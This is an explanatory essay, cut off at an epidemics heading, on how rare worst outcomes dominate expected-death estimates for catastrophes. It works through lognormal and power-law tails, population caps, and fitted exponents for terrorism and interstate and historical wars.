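# How the tail of the severity distribution drives expected deaths in catastrophic risk estimates

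## Expected deaths and what it means for the worst outcomes to dominate them

A hazard's expected deaths are the sum of its possible death tolls, each multiplied by its probability. Researchers use this number to compare hazards that differ in both frequency and death toll, such as Ebola outbreaks and influenza pandemics. For the largest catastrophes, the possible tolls range from a few thousand people to most of humanity. With a range this wide, a few very improbable outcomes can account for nearly all of the expected deaths, in which case the estimate depends mostly on events that nobody has observed.

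Actuaries price flood and storm insurance with the same arithmetic. *Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* (2021), a paper from the Casualty Actuarial Society, splits the average loss in a year into the mean number of events and the mean loss per event. For deaths the split is

expected deaths per year = event frequency × mean severity

where severity means the toll of a single event. (The rule assumes that the size of events does not depend on how many there are.) A disaster that comes once a century and kills a million people on average has expected deaths of 10,000 a year, and so does one that kills 10,000 people every year.

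*Pandemic risk* (Fan, Jamison and Summers, 2017) puts expected deaths from influenza pandemics at about 720,000 a year. Hardly any year has a pandemic death toll near that figure. Most years have no pandemic, and the 1918 pandemic killed at least 20 million people.

### How the mean pulls away from the median

Suppose a hazard strikes once a century on average and, when it does, the toll follows the probabilities below. All the numbers are imaginary.

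| Deaths | Probability, given an event | Probability of a higher toll | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 60% | 40% | 6,000 |
| 100,000 | 20% | 20% | 20,000 |
| 1 million | 10% | 10% | 100,000 |
| 10 million | 9% | 1% | 900,000 |
| 1 billion | 1% | 0% | 10,000,000 |

The last column adds up to a mean of about 11 million deaths. The median is 10,000, because 60% of events kill that many and none kills fewer. The mean is roughly 1,100 times the median, and 99% of events kill fewer people than the mean. A record of ten such events would have about a 90% chance of not including the outcome that contributes most of the mean.

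The mean is much more sensitive to errors about the worst outcome than to errors about the most common one. Raising the most common death toll from 10,000 to 100,000 would increase the mean by half a percent. Raising the probability of the worst outcome from 1% to 2%, with the extra percentage point taken from the row above, would nearly double the mean, to about 21 million.

The first two columns form a *severity distribution*, which gives the probability of each death toll if an event of the stated kind happens. Its *tail* is the upper end, where outcomes are rare and large. The third column gives the *exceedance probability*, P(S > s), the probability that severity S is greater than a given level s. Engineers plot exceedance probabilities against fatalities on logarithmic scales and call the result an FN curve. The nuclear industry introduced these curves in the 1960s, according to *Definition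 of Risk*, a TU Delft textbook chapter.

The mean is the area under the exceedance curve, as the imaginary hazard shows. Every event kills at least 10,000 people. A further 90,000 die in 40% of events, a further 900,000 in 20%, a further 9 million in 10%, and a further 990 million in 1%. Multiplying each number of deaths by its probability and adding the results gives a mean of 11,026,000, the same as before. The final 990 million deaths contribute 9.9 million of that mean, although they occur in only 1% of events.

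The mean alone does not show whether the worst outcomes dominate it. As the TU Delft chapter points out, the same expected value can come from many scenarios with small consequences or from a few with very large ones. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) rejected "probability times consequence" as a definition of risk. They defined risk as a full list of scenarios, each with its probability and consequence. They held that multiplying the two numbers loses information even for a single scenario, because an improbable disaster and a frequent nuisance can have the same product.

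*Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* reports an informal survey from a 2008 conference in Oxford, in which participants gave a natural pandemic a 5% chance of killing more than a billion people before 2100 and an engineered one 10%. The two hazards look similar at that severity, but for human extinction the answers were 0.05% and 2%, a forty-fold gap. These are old opinions from a self-selected group and deserve little weight as forecasts, but nobody could have inferred the gap in extinction risk from the billion-death figures alone.

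### A working definition of dominance

The quantile contribution can measure how far the worst outcomes "dominate" an estimate. *Insights into Tail-Based and Order Statistics* (Maleki Almani, 2025) describes it as the proportion of a total that comes from the cases above a chosen rank. Statements such as "20% of the population owns 80% of the land" use this measure.

An estimate is *tail-dominated* here if the worst 10% of outcomes, given an event, account for more than half of expected deaths. The imaginary hazard meets this definition because its two worst rows have a combined probability of 10% and account for 99% of expected deaths. Both cut-offs are conventions, and the difference between a share of 48% and one of 52% is unimportant.

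Tail dominance also differs from having a heavy tail, which Maleki Almani defines as a tail that falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Death tolls cannot strictly have a heavy tail, because no event can kill more people than are alive. But a distribution with a maximum can still be tail-dominated, as the table shows.

*On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions* (2014) shows that with fat tails, the share measured in a sample tends to fall below the true share. With very fat tails, the gap stays significant even in very large samples. Past events are such a sample, so a historical record that fails the 50% test is weaker evidence against tail dominance than it appears.

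### Dominance per year and dominance given an event

The words "given an event" are important in the definition because "tail dominance" refers to two different claims, one of which has almost no content.

If a disaster strikes once a century and always kills exactly one million people, its severity does not vary. Yet the worst 1% of years account for all its deaths, because the other 99% have no disaster. Any sufficiently rare hazard shows this *annual dominance*. It follows from rarity and is not evidence of how bad the events can get.

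*Conditional dominance* is the claim that, among events that occur, the worst ones cause most of the deaths. This claim about severity can be false, as the hurricane example in *Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* shows. The example assumes at most one hurricane a year, with a total probability of 9%. Category 4 and 5 storms make up exactly a tenth of the hurricanes but account for only a third of the average annual loss (93,000 of 278,000), so the loss given a hurricane is not tail-dominated. The worst 10% of years still account for all of the loss, because 91% of years have no hurricane.

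Readers cannot always tell which claim a published figure supports. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, an essay on the statistics of war, attributes 98.8% of annual conflict deaths, measured as a share of world population, to cases in which that share was at least 0.01% (about 800,000 people today). Because this percentage is based on yearly tolls, it reflects both how often large wars happen and how large they are. It also uses a severity threshold rather than a fixed fraction of cases, and it cannot by itself establish whether the worst tenth of wars account for most of the deaths.

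Fan and colleagues conclude that most of the expected loss from pandemic influenza comes from rare, severe pandemics. They assume 0.93 expected deaths per 10,000 people per year from severe pandemics, modelled on 1918, and 0.05 from moderate ones, so severe pandemics account for about 95% of the total. They also list six pandemics since the 1700s that killed between 0.03% and 0.08% of the world's people, and cite a modelled annual probability of 0.5% to 1% for one on the scale of 1918. Based on those figures, roughly a sixth to a third of influenza pandemics are severe.

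This comparison is among pandemics, so it bears on conditional dominance, but it doesn't prove dominance by the 10% standard. If all severe pandemics were equally deadly, the worst tenth of pandemics would account for only about 30% to 60% of expected deaths. Variation among the severe ones would raise that share, and Fan and colleagues did fit a very fat-tailed curve, but they call their estimates of risk and severity relatively crude.

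The share of expected deaths that comes from the worst outcomes also depends on what counts as an event. *Global health 2050* counts at least four influenza pandemics and two global coronavirus outbreaks between 1918 and COVID-19, all far less deadly than COVID-19. If every local outbreak counts, the worst tenth of events will account for nearly all expected deaths, but it may not if only pandemics on the scale of COVID-19 count.

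In the imaginary table, restricting "events" to death tolls of a million or more raises mean severity from 11 million to 55 million and cuts the frequency from once a century to once in 500 years. Expected deaths per year barely change, because the excluded events contributed little. The share of expected deaths from the worst tenth of events falls from 99% to 92%. That hazard is extreme enough to be tail-dominated under either definition, but a milder one could be tail-dominated under one and not the other.

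*Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (Hanson, 2007) makes perhaps the strongest conditional claim in this literature, that for wars and earthquakes most of the expected harm should occur in extreme events that kill most people on Earth. The following sections test conditional dominance for wars and other hazards, and note where a figure supports only annual dominance.

### Varied events and unknown answers

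A severity distribution can be wide because events of the same kind differ, with some killing thousands of people and others millions. It can also be wide because every such event would kill about the same number of people, but nobody knows what that number is.

Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, uses dice to illustrate the difference between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. Someone who throws a balanced die knows that each face has a probability of one in six but can't predict which will come up. Risk analysts call this randomness *aleatory* uncertainty. If the die may be loaded, the thrower doesn't know the probabilities either, and this lack of knowledge is *epistemic* uncertainty.

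Both readings fit the imaginary table. If the probabilities describe randomness, one event in a hundred kills a billion people. If they describe our ignorance, there is a 1% chance that a dire theory is correct and every event kills a billion people, and a 99% chance that no event kills more than 10 million. Expected deaths for the next event are 11 million in both cases.

The two cases lead to different estimates once an event has happened. Suppose it kills 100,000 people. If the spread came from variation between events, the analyst has learned little and the mean should stay near 11 million. If it came from ignorance, that single event refutes the dire theory and the mean drops to about 1 million. Research can also lower the mean without any event, or raise it by making the dire theory more credible.

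The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) says that when a decision is hard because too little is known, more research before deciding may be worthwhile if time allows. It adds that better information can increase uncertainty by exposing doubts nobody had recognised.

Kaplan and Garrick distinguished "frequency", the result of repeated trials, including imagined ones, from "probability", a state of knowledge. In their method, an analyst first draws a curve of how often each level of damage would occur if the same situation were repeated many times. Since nobody knows the true curve, the analyst then draws a family of curves and assigns a probability to each.

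The distinction is useful for estimating deaths because it separates doubts that further study might settle from variation that would remain afterwards, but some authorities doubt that it is fundamental. A National Academies review of guidance on earthquake hazard notes the guidance's own concession that all uncertainty may come from lack of knowledge. With enough data, a physicist could perhaps predict the roll of a die.

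The definition of tail dominance applies to the combined distribution, so "the worst 10% of outcomes" may mean the worst tenth of events or a single pessimistic theory that an analyst considers 10% likely. Estimates for nuclear winter, the main case below, vary a good deal because of uncertainty about which theory is right. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) describes a disagreement between modelling teams over how much smoke the same nuclear war would send into the upper atmosphere.

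### What a count of deaths leaves out

Expected deaths capture only part of how bad a risk is. Paté-Cornell calls expected value a simple but insufficient definition of risk, since a risk-averse decision maker gives extreme outcomes more weight than the average does. That decision maker might pay more to prevent a 1% chance of a billion deaths than to prevent ten million certain deaths, even though the expected deaths are equal.

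A catastrophe that kills 99% of the roughly 8 billion people alive causes 7.92 billion deaths, and extinction causes 80 million more, an increase of about 1%. But extinction also means that no later generation will exist, and death counts don't include people who are never born. In longtermism, an ethical view that places high moral value on the lives of future generations, that loss is a central reason to prevent extinction.

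ÓhÉigeartaigh also reports that some critics argue that focusing on hypothetical future lives draws attention away from catastrophes already under way, particularly those of marginalised and indigenous peoples. Others fear that such high stakes could be used to justify extreme measures, including pre-emptive military action.

From here on, expected deaths include only people now alive, unless stated otherwise. The main reason is that counting the loss of future generations would decide in advance whether the worst outcomes dominate. There could be many times 8 billion future people, so even a small chance of extinction would outweigh every other outcome, and almost any estimate that included it would be tail-dominated. That result would come from the value placed on future people, regardless of how many deaths wars and epidemics have caused. With a ceiling of about 8 billion deaths, an estimate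 can be tail-dominated only if its worst outcomes are probable enough.

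## How the shape of a distribution sets its average

The worst outcomes dominate the mean if the exceedance probability P(S > s) falls slowly enough as the toll s rises. If every tenfold rise in the toll makes an event a hundred times rarer, large events add little to the mean. If the same rise makes an event only five times rarer, large events contribute more than small ones.

### Thin tails

Nearly everyone's height is close to the average. If men average 180 cm with a standard deviation of 7 cm, the tallest tenth account for just under 11% of all men's combined height. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* gives the heights of the tallest and shortest men on record as 272 cm and 57 cm, a ratio of 4.8. For the populations of American towns and cities, the ratio of largest to smallest is at least 150,000.

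Death tolls can vary much more than heights do and still have a thin tail. If the death toll S follows an exponential distribution with mean M, then P(S > s) = exp(−s/M). About one event in 22,000 exceeds ten times the mean, and one in 485 million exceeds twenty times the mean. The worst 10% of events have death tolls above 2.3 times the mean. Events above any threshold exceed it by M on average, so the worst 10% average 3.3 times the mean and account for 33% of expected deaths. That share is the same for every value of M, so a hazard with exponential severity could kill 100 million people in an average event without being tail-dominated.

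### The lognormal distribution

Severity is lognormal if its natural logarithm follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. Severity is then S = m × exp(σZ), where m is the median toll and Z is a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The *lognormal spread*, σ, determines how unequal the outcomes are. At Z = 1, one standard deviation above the median, the toll is 2.7 times the median if σ = 1 and 20 times the median if σ = 3.

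The mean and the tail shares both come from one step of algebra. The probability of an outcome near Z = z is proportional to exp(−z²/2), and its toll is proportional to exp(σz). Its contribution to the mean is the product of the two, and the exponent of that product can be rewritten:

σz − z²/2 = σ²/2 − (z − σ)²/2

The last term describes the same bell curve, moved up so that its centre is at σ instead of 0. The term σ²/2 is a constant that multiplies the whole curve by exp(σ²/2). Hence

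mean = median × exp(σ²/2)

and, since the contributions form a bell curve centred on σ,

share of the mean from outcomes above z = Φ(σ − z)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. *Bayesian approach to Lorenz curve using time series grouped data* (2019) has an equivalent formula for the share of income that goes to the poorest part of a population. Only σ appears in it. If every toll were ten times larger, the mean would be ten times larger too, but the worst tenth of outcomes would supply the same share of it.

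The worst 10% of outcomes lie above z = 1.28 and the worst 1% above z = 2.33, which gives the following values.

| Spread σ | 95th percentile ÷ 5th percentile | Mean ÷ median | Share from worst 10% | Share from worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 1.65 | 39% | 9% |
| 1.28 | 68 | 2.3 | 50% | 15% |
| 2 | 720 | 7.4 | 76% | 37% |
| 3 | 19,000 | 90 | 96% | 75% |

A lognormal estimate becomes tail-dominated at σ = 1.28, where the 90% interval spans a factor of about 68. For example, an analyst who is 90% sure that an event would kill between 1 million and 68 million people has an estimate at this threshold. That interval is not especially wide for global catastrophes, where plausible death tolls can run from thousands to billions.

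In a lognormal distribution, where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of severity, half of the mean comes from outcomes more than σ standard deviations above the median on the log scale. With σ = 2, those outcomes have a probability of 1 in 44. With σ = 3, the probability is 1 in 740, so a record of 100 events has an 87% chance of containing none.

### Why multiplying uncertain factors gives a roughly lognormal result

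Analysts often estimate deaths by multiplying several factors. For a pandemic, these might be the number of people exposed, the fraction of them infected and the fraction of the infected who die. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. Newman explains that, by the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent random numbers is approximately normal, almost regardless of how the individual numbers vary. The product is therefore approximately lognormal.

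When independent quantities are added, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add as well. The spread of the product therefore follows from

σ² = σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …

Suppose an analyst is 90% sure of each factor to within a multiple of three in either direction, which gives each factor a spread of 0.67. With one such factor, the worst 10% of outcomes supply 27% of the mean. Multiplying four of them gives a spread of 1.34, and the worst 10% supply 52%. Multiplying nine gives a spread of 2, and the share rises to 76%. Several modest uncertainties multiplied together can therefore produce an estimate whose mean comes mostly from the tail.

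The square of the total spread is the sum of the squares of the factors' spreads, so the least certain factor contributes the most. If one factor has a spread of 2 and three others each have a spread of 0.5, the total spread is 2.18. Learning the three narrow factors exactly would reduce it only to 2, while halving the spread of the wide one would reduce it to 1.32, close to the threshold for tail dominance.

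The rule assumes that the factors are independent. If they tend to rise and fall together, the total spread is larger. With perfect correlation, the spreads themselves add, so the four factors above would have a combined spread of 2.67 instead of 1.34, and the worst 10% of outcomes would account for 92% of the mean. Negative correlation makes the total spread smaller.

The lognormal approximation is also least reliable in the tail, where most of the mean may be. For example, suppose a toll depends on twenty independent factors, each equally likely to double or halve it. The median multiplier is 1 and the true mean is 1.25²⁰, or about 87. The lognormal formula gives a mean of 122, which is 40% too high, but it correctly places most of the mean in the tail. Sixteen or more doublings occur in only 0.6% of cases and supply 63% of the true mean.

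Simulations of such products can easily miss those cases. Clark University's *Random multiplicative processes* explains that the most probable results are likely to dominate a short simulation. With more trials, rare results begin to appear and the average fluctuates greatly. It settles at its true value only after many more trials. In the example of twenty factors, a simulation of 100 trials has a 55% chance of containing no case with sixteen or more doublings.

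### Power laws

In a power law, every tenfold rise in the toll reduces the exceedance probability by the same factor. Above some minimum toll m,

P(S > s) = (s/m)^(−α)

which is the form P(S > s) = k·s^(−α) with k = m^α. The *tail exponent*, α, sets the rate of decline. With α = 2, events that exceed ten times a given toll are a hundred times rarer than events that exceed the toll itself, and with α = 1 they are ten times rarer. Many papers, including Newman's, give the exponent of the probability density, which is larger by one. All exponents here are tail exponents, converted where necessary.

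The mean is the area under the exceedance curve, as it was for the imaginary hazard. Every event kills at least m people, and the area beyond m is m/(α − 1) if α is above 1, so

mean = m × α/(α − 1)

*Sandpile Universality in Social Inequality* (2023) uses the same expression for incomes.

The share of the mean that comes from the worst events follows from a special property of power laws, which is that the part of the curve above any threshold is again a power law with the same exponent. The worst fraction p of events starts at a toll of m × p^(−1/α). By the formula above, the mean of those events is α/(α − 1) times that starting toll. Multiplying by their probability p and dividing by the overall mean leaves

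share from the worst fraction p = p^(1 − 1/α)

| Tail exponent α | Mean ÷ median | Share from worst 10% | Share from worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 32% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 1.9 | 46% | 22% |
| 1.2 | 3.4 | 68% | 46% |
| 1.1 | 5.9 | 81% | 66% |

The worst 10% of events account for more than half of expected deaths when the exponent α falls below about 1.43. The exponents of real data sets typically lie between 1 and 2 (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007, *Power-law distributions in empirical data*). The threshold is inside that range, so knowing that a hazard follows a power law is not enough to tell whether it is tail-dominated.

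The tail can dominate expected deaths even when most of those deaths come from events that are not enormous. Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, fitted a power law with α = 1.4 to terrorist attacks that killed at least ten people. With that exponent, the worst 10% of those attacks account for 52% of the expected deaths, but an attack needs to kill only 52 people to be in that group. Even if the power law held at much greater severities, attacks that killed more than a million people would account for just 1% of expected deaths.

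Hanson lists floods, tornadoes and terrorism, which have published exponents of 1.35 to 1.4, among the hazards whose largest events planners can mostly ignore when the concern is social collapse. These hazards can still be tail-dominated by the 10% standard, because Hanson is judging the absolute size of the events.

### Tail exponents of one and below

Each factor of ten in severity, such as tolls from 10,000 to 100,000, contributes 10^(1 − α) times as much to the mean as the factor of ten below it. For α = 1.4 this ratio is 0.4, so contributions shrink as tolls grow. At α = 1 the ratio is 1, because events ten times as large are ten times as rare. Tolls from 1,000 to 8 billion span almost seven factors of ten, so at α = 1 each would supply about a seventh of expected deaths.

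When α is below 1, contributions to the mean grow with severity, so without an upper limit on tolls the mean is infinite. It is also infinite at α = 1, because equal contributions add up without limit. Any actual set of events still has a finite average, but Newman explains that when the mean is infinite, this average can differ enormously from one set to the next, so one set's average is no guide to another's.

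The largest of n events grows roughly in proportion to n^(1/α). With α = 0.5, a record ten times as long will typically contain a worst event 100 times as large, and the average toll in the record will be about ten times as high. *Power-laws in economy and finance* describes a similar effect in wealth, where an exponent below 1 means that a few individuals hold a substantial share of the total no matter how large the population is.

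### What the population cap does

No event can kill more people than are alive, so the mean number of deaths is always finite. Similarly, no wildfire can be larger than the forest it burns. Newman describes a model of forest fires with a tail exponent of about 0.19, which would give an infinite mean fire size in an infinite forest, but the mean is finite in any real forest.

A cap does not make large events unimportant, though. For α below 1, it moves most of the weight to the events just below it. The contribution of all events up to a toll x grows as x^(1 − α), so if the probability density simply stops at the cap,

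share from events that kill more than a fraction f of the population = 1 − f^(1 − α)

For war deaths, Hanson cites an exponent of 0.41. With that value, events that kill between 10% and 100% of the population account for 1 − 0.1^0.59, or about 74%, of expected deaths. Events that kill more than half account for 34%, and those that kill less than 1% account for 7%. The formula treats the minimum toll as zero, but a minimum of 1,000 deaths would change the 74% by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

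Stopping the density at the cap means assuming that a shock more than strong enough to kill everyone never happens. Hanson considers two other treatments. In his hard cutoff, such a shock kills the whole population T. In his soft cutoff, the number of deaths D for a shock of strength S follows 1/D = 1/S + 1/T, so a few especially resistant or remote people survive even very strong shocks. With α = 0.41 and the same frequency of small events, the three treatments compare as follows.

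| Treatment of the cap | Share from events that kill more than 10% | Expected deaths, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Density stops at the cap | 74% | 1.0 |
| Soft cutoff | 86% | 1.9 |
| Hard cutoff | 89% | 2.4 |

Expected deaths are only about a quarter higher with the hard cutoff than with the soft one, but the chance of extinction is far higher. In Hanson's illustration, the hard cutoff gives roughly a one in a thousand chance each year of an event that kills everyone, while the soft cutoff gives less than one in three million. He had no data on events of that size and offered both curves as guesses. An analyst could therefore have a fairly stable estimate of expected deaths and almost no idea of the probability of extinction.

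The cap can matter for a lognormal too. With a median of 100 million deaths and σ = 3, the formula gives a mean of 9 billion, more than the number of people alive. If every toll above 8 billion counts as 8 billion, the mean falls to about 1.1 billion. Half of that comes from the 7% of outcomes in which everyone dies.

### A small chance of near-total loss

Lognormal and power-law distributions both describe small and large events with one smooth curve, but a hazard may have two distinct kinds of outcome. Hanson uses supernovae as an example of a hazard with few small events, since one that killed anybody on Earth would probably kill many people. A hazard that is usually mild might also have a second, far deadlier mechanism that operates only occasionally.

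If near-total loss has probability q and kills L people, and all other events average M deaths, then

mean = (1 − q) × M + q × L

Suppose the death tolls of ordinary events are lognormal with a median of 100,000 and σ = 1, so their mean, M, is about 165,000. If each event also has a 0.1% chance of killing 7 billion people, the overall mean rises to about 7.2 million, and 98% of that comes from the events that kill 7 billion.

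As with the imaginary hazard, the mean depends almost entirely on q, the probability of the worst outcome. The exponent or spread of the distribution of ordinary events hardly affects it. A curve fitted to those events would give no information about q, so evidence about q has to come from understanding the mechanism. The same arithmetic applies if q is the probability that a dire theory is true.

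In this example, near-total loss supplies at least half of the mean once q reaches about 1 in 42,000. If q rises above 20%, the estimate is no longer tail-dominated, although the hazard is far worse. The deaths are then spread over a larger fraction of outcomes, so the worst tenth supply less than half of the mean.

### Curves that agree on the data and differ beyond it

On logarithmic axes, the exceedance curve of a power law is a straight line. A lognormal curve bends downwards, but Newman points out that a small enough part of it looks straight, and with a large σ that part can cover most of the available data. The two distributions can also come from nearly the same process. Repeated multiplication by random factors produces a lognormal, but adding a lower limit on the product produces a power law instead. Theory alone may therefore not show which distribution is right.

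Choosing a power-law tail over a lognormal one can raise expected deaths several-fold, even when the two distributions nearly agree on smaller events. Take a lognormal with a median of 1,000 deaths and σ = 3. A power law with α = 0.73 gives the same exceedance probabilities at 47,000 deaths (10%) and 1.07 million deaths (1%), and stays within 13% of the lognormal between those points. The probability of exceeding a billion deaths is 1 in 485,000 under the lognormal and 1 in 15,000 under the power law. If every toll above 8 billion is counted as 8 billion, replacing only the worst 1% of the lognormal with the power law raises the mean from about 90,000 deaths to about 420,000.

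A record of 100 events would probably not be enough to identify the correct curve. Clauset and colleagues drew samples of 100 values from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential distribution, keeping only values above a common minimum. All three samples looked roughly straight on logarithmic axes. With samples of that size or smaller, their statistical test did not, on average, rule out a power law for any of the three distributions. With larger samples, it did rule one out for the lognormal and the exponential. The researchers warn that forecasts of rare, large events can differ enormously between curves that fit the data about equally well.

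Clauset and Woodard took a database of 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks from 1968 to 2007 and removed the attack on New York of 11 September 2001, which killed 2,749 people according to the database. The largest remaining attack killed about 500. They used the remaining data to estimate the chance of at least one attack as deadly as the one they removed. A power law gave 30%, a stretched exponential (a curve that falls faster than a power law but more slowly than an exponential) gave 19%, and a lognormal gave 11%. They tested the three curves but could not establish that any of them fitted better than the others.

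They concluded that the size of the attack was not a statistical outlier, since every model gave it a substantial probability. A published reply, *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist event"* (2014), disputes this by fitting a more flexible curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, whose tail can be heavy or thin. The estimated chance of an attack that large was 9% when the fit used attacks with more than 10 deaths, 1% with more than 50 and practically zero with more than 100. The disagreement is mainly about which attacks are informative about the largest ones. The reply questions whether all 853 attacks with more than 10 deaths are comparable to 9/11, but a cut-off of 100 leaves only 33 attacks for estimating the tail.

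All of these estimates are for a death toll between five and six times that of the next largest attack. Estimating the chance of a billion deaths requires extrapolating much further beyond the data, since a billion is up to 50 times the toll of the 1918 influenza pandemic.

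## What past wars and epidemics show about the largest events

Hanson used tail exponents published by other researchers. For deaths, these were 0.41 for both wars and earthquakes, 0.58 for hurricanes, 0.26 for whooping cough and measles, and 1.4 for terrorist attacks. Because all the exponents except the one for terrorist attacks are below 1, Hanson concluded that most expected deaths from wars, earthquakes, hurricanes and plagues come from events that kill a large fraction of the world's population.

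That conclusion holds only if the exponents apply far beyond the events used to estimate them. Hanson acknowledged this and called the power law a reference case. An earthquake, for example, kills people within reach of its shaking or of a tsunami, so a toll in the billions would need some further mechanism. Hanson suggested social collapse. He noticed that earthquakes have an exponent of 1 for energy but 0.41 for deaths, and thought the difference might reflect disproportionate social damage from large disasters. But no recorded earthquake has come close to causing a global collapse.

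Hanson's two estimates of annual extinction risk, about one in a thousand with the hard cutoff and less than one in three million with the soft one, are based on even less evidence. The soft-cutoff figure is the chance that nobody survives. Hanson assumed that humanity would need about a hundred survivors living near one another to recover, and the chance of fewer than a hundred surviving was one in 500,000 a year. (His printed formula for the hard cutoff sets deaths to the larger of the shock and the population, which would mean that every disaster kills everyone, so he must have meant the smaller.)

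The worst tenth of wars could cause most war deaths even if Hanson were wrong about all this and no war ever killed more than 2% of humanity. The historical record can test this weaker claim about the worst tenth fairly well, but it contains very little evidence about Hanson's claim.

### How researchers fit and test a tail

Many researchers have estimated exponents by using least squares to fit a straight line to the data on logarithmic axes. Clauset and colleagues warned that this method can give substantially wrong values, and that even a correct value doesn't show whether the data follow a power law. They proposed a different procedure, which later studies of war adopted.

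The analyst picks a minimum toll m, because few real data sets follow a power law at every size. For the n events above that minimum, the analyst then finds the exponent that makes the observed tolls most probable:

α = n / (sum of ln(s/m) over the n events)

The exponent α is much less sensitive than the average to a single bad death toll, which makes it useful when the sources are poor. Suppose five wars killed 2, 5, 10, 50 and 1,000 times the minimum. The natural logarithms of these numbers add up to 15.4, so α is 5/15.4, or 0.32. If historians had exaggerated the largest toll tenfold, correcting it would raise α to 0.38 but reduce the average toll to less than a sixth of its original value.

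The analyst repeats the calculation for many possible minimums and keeps the one with the smallest Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest vertical gap between the fitted curve and the data. A computer then draws thousands of artificial data sets from the fitted power law. The p-value is the fraction of these with a gap at least as large as the real one. If it is very small, the power law describes the data poorly. A large p-value shows only that the data are consistent with a power law, so the last step is to compare the power law with alternatives such as the lognormal.

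The estimation method can matter as much as the data. Roberts and Turcotte estimated a tail exponent of about 0.4 from a list of wars between 1816 and 1980, and Newman got 0.8 from the same list. If the density stops at the population cap, wars that kill more than 10% of humanity account for 75% of expected deaths with the first exponent and 37% with the second.

### Wars between states since 1823

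Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, applied the newer procedure to 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Severity, measured in battle deaths, ranged from 1,000, the minimum for inclusion, to 16.6 million in the Second World War. A power law fits the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. Its tail exponent is 0.53 (standard error 0.07), and the p-value for the fit is 0.78. Including the smaller wars makes the curve bend slightly.

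With that exponent, interstate wars pass the 10% test without extrapolation. Even if no war could be deadlier than the Second World War, the deadliest tenth of wars above Clauset's minimum would account for about 84% of expected battle deaths.

The fit is much less informative about larger wars. In *War size distribution*, González-Val (2015) used the same procedure on two collections of war data and found only moderate support for a power law. He could not reject a lognormal distribution, which would make the very largest wars rarer than a power law would.

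Clauset also asked whether large wars have become less likely. He defined large wars as the deadliest quarter, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths. Nineteen of them began between 1823 and 1939, but only five between 1940 and 2003. He then simulated histories in which the underlying risk never changed, and about 62% contained a period at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940. The post-war pattern would have to continue for roughly another century before it could be statistically distinguished from chance. With so few large wars, the test has little statistical power and can rule out only a dramatic change, so it is weak evidence that the risk has stayed the same.

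The magazine Nautilus reports Clauset's forecast for a war with a billion battle deaths, assuming the risk has not changed. The median wait is 1,339 years, with a 5% chance that such a war comes within 400 years and a 95% chance that it comes within 11,000. The fitted exponent alone gives almost the same median. Fifty-one wars above the minimum began in 181 years, and about one in 540 wars of that size would exceed a billion battle deaths, so the average wait would be 1,900 years and the median about 1,300. The calculation extends the curve to 60 times the battle deaths of the largest war in the data.

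### Two thousand years of violent conflict

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, used a longer and rougher record. It has 565 conflicts from AD 1 to 2015, each with more than 3,000 casualties, and it includes civil wars, civilian victims and mass killing by dictatorships. Above 25,000 casualties, the 331 remaining conflicts have a tail exponent of about 0.67. (Cirillo and Taleb report its inverse, ξ, as 1.50.)

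To fit such a heavy tail without ignoring the population cap, Cirillo and Taleb converted each toll Y into a number Z that has no upper limit:

Z = L − H × ln((H − Y)/(H − L))

Here L is the minimum toll and H is the world population. With a population of 8 billion and a very small minimum, a toll of 80 million barely changes, becoming 80.4 million. A toll of 4 billion becomes 5.5 billion, 7.9 billion becomes 35 billion, and the death of everyone becomes infinity. They fitted a generalised Pareto distribution to the converted values, then converted the fitted distribution back to real deaths, which gave a finite mean they call the shadow mean.

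They also rescaled past tolls to the 2015 population. Conflicts with more than 145,000 rescaled deaths had an average toll of 17.7 million in the data, while the shadow mean was 36.9 million. Under their fitted values, conflicts that would kill more than a tenth of humanity account for roughly 70% of the shadow mean.

That share depends partly on the conversion formula, which sets how the curve approaches the cap. A shock with Z = 35 billion leaves 1.25% of people alive under Cirillo and Taleb's formula and 19% under Hanson's soft cutoff. No data exist at that severity to test which formula is more accurate.

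Cirillo and Taleb created 100,000 versions of the record by randomly removing up to 10% of the conflicts above 25,000 casualties, and the tail exponent stayed below 1 in more than 99% of them. But they note that historians are much more likely to have missed small wars than wars that killed a million people, and random removal doesn't test for this. Missing small wars lower the estimated exponent, which makes the tail look heavier than it is. The bias may be modest, since the estimate rises only to 0.71 when the data are limited to wars since 1500, which are better recorded.

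Rescaling deaths to today's population has a larger effect on how severe past wars appear. The Second World War killed about 73 million people, more than any other conflict on the list and about 1% of today's population. China's Three Kingdoms wars of the third century killed an estimated 38 million, but that was 19% of everyone then alive. The same share of the 2015 population would be nearly 1.4 billion people, so a reader who accepts the rescaling could say that a billion-death war has a precedent.

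The Three Kingdoms precedent should be used carefully, because the name covers about 60 years of fighting and death estimates for ancient wars are very uncertain. Estimates for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China range from 8 million to 36 million deaths. Scholars long relied on tax censuses for that war, and the fall in the recorded population may partly reflect a shortage of tax collectors. Clauset objects to rescaling in general because it assumes that war deaths grow in proportion to population, and he sees little evidence for that.

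### Epidemics since 429 BC

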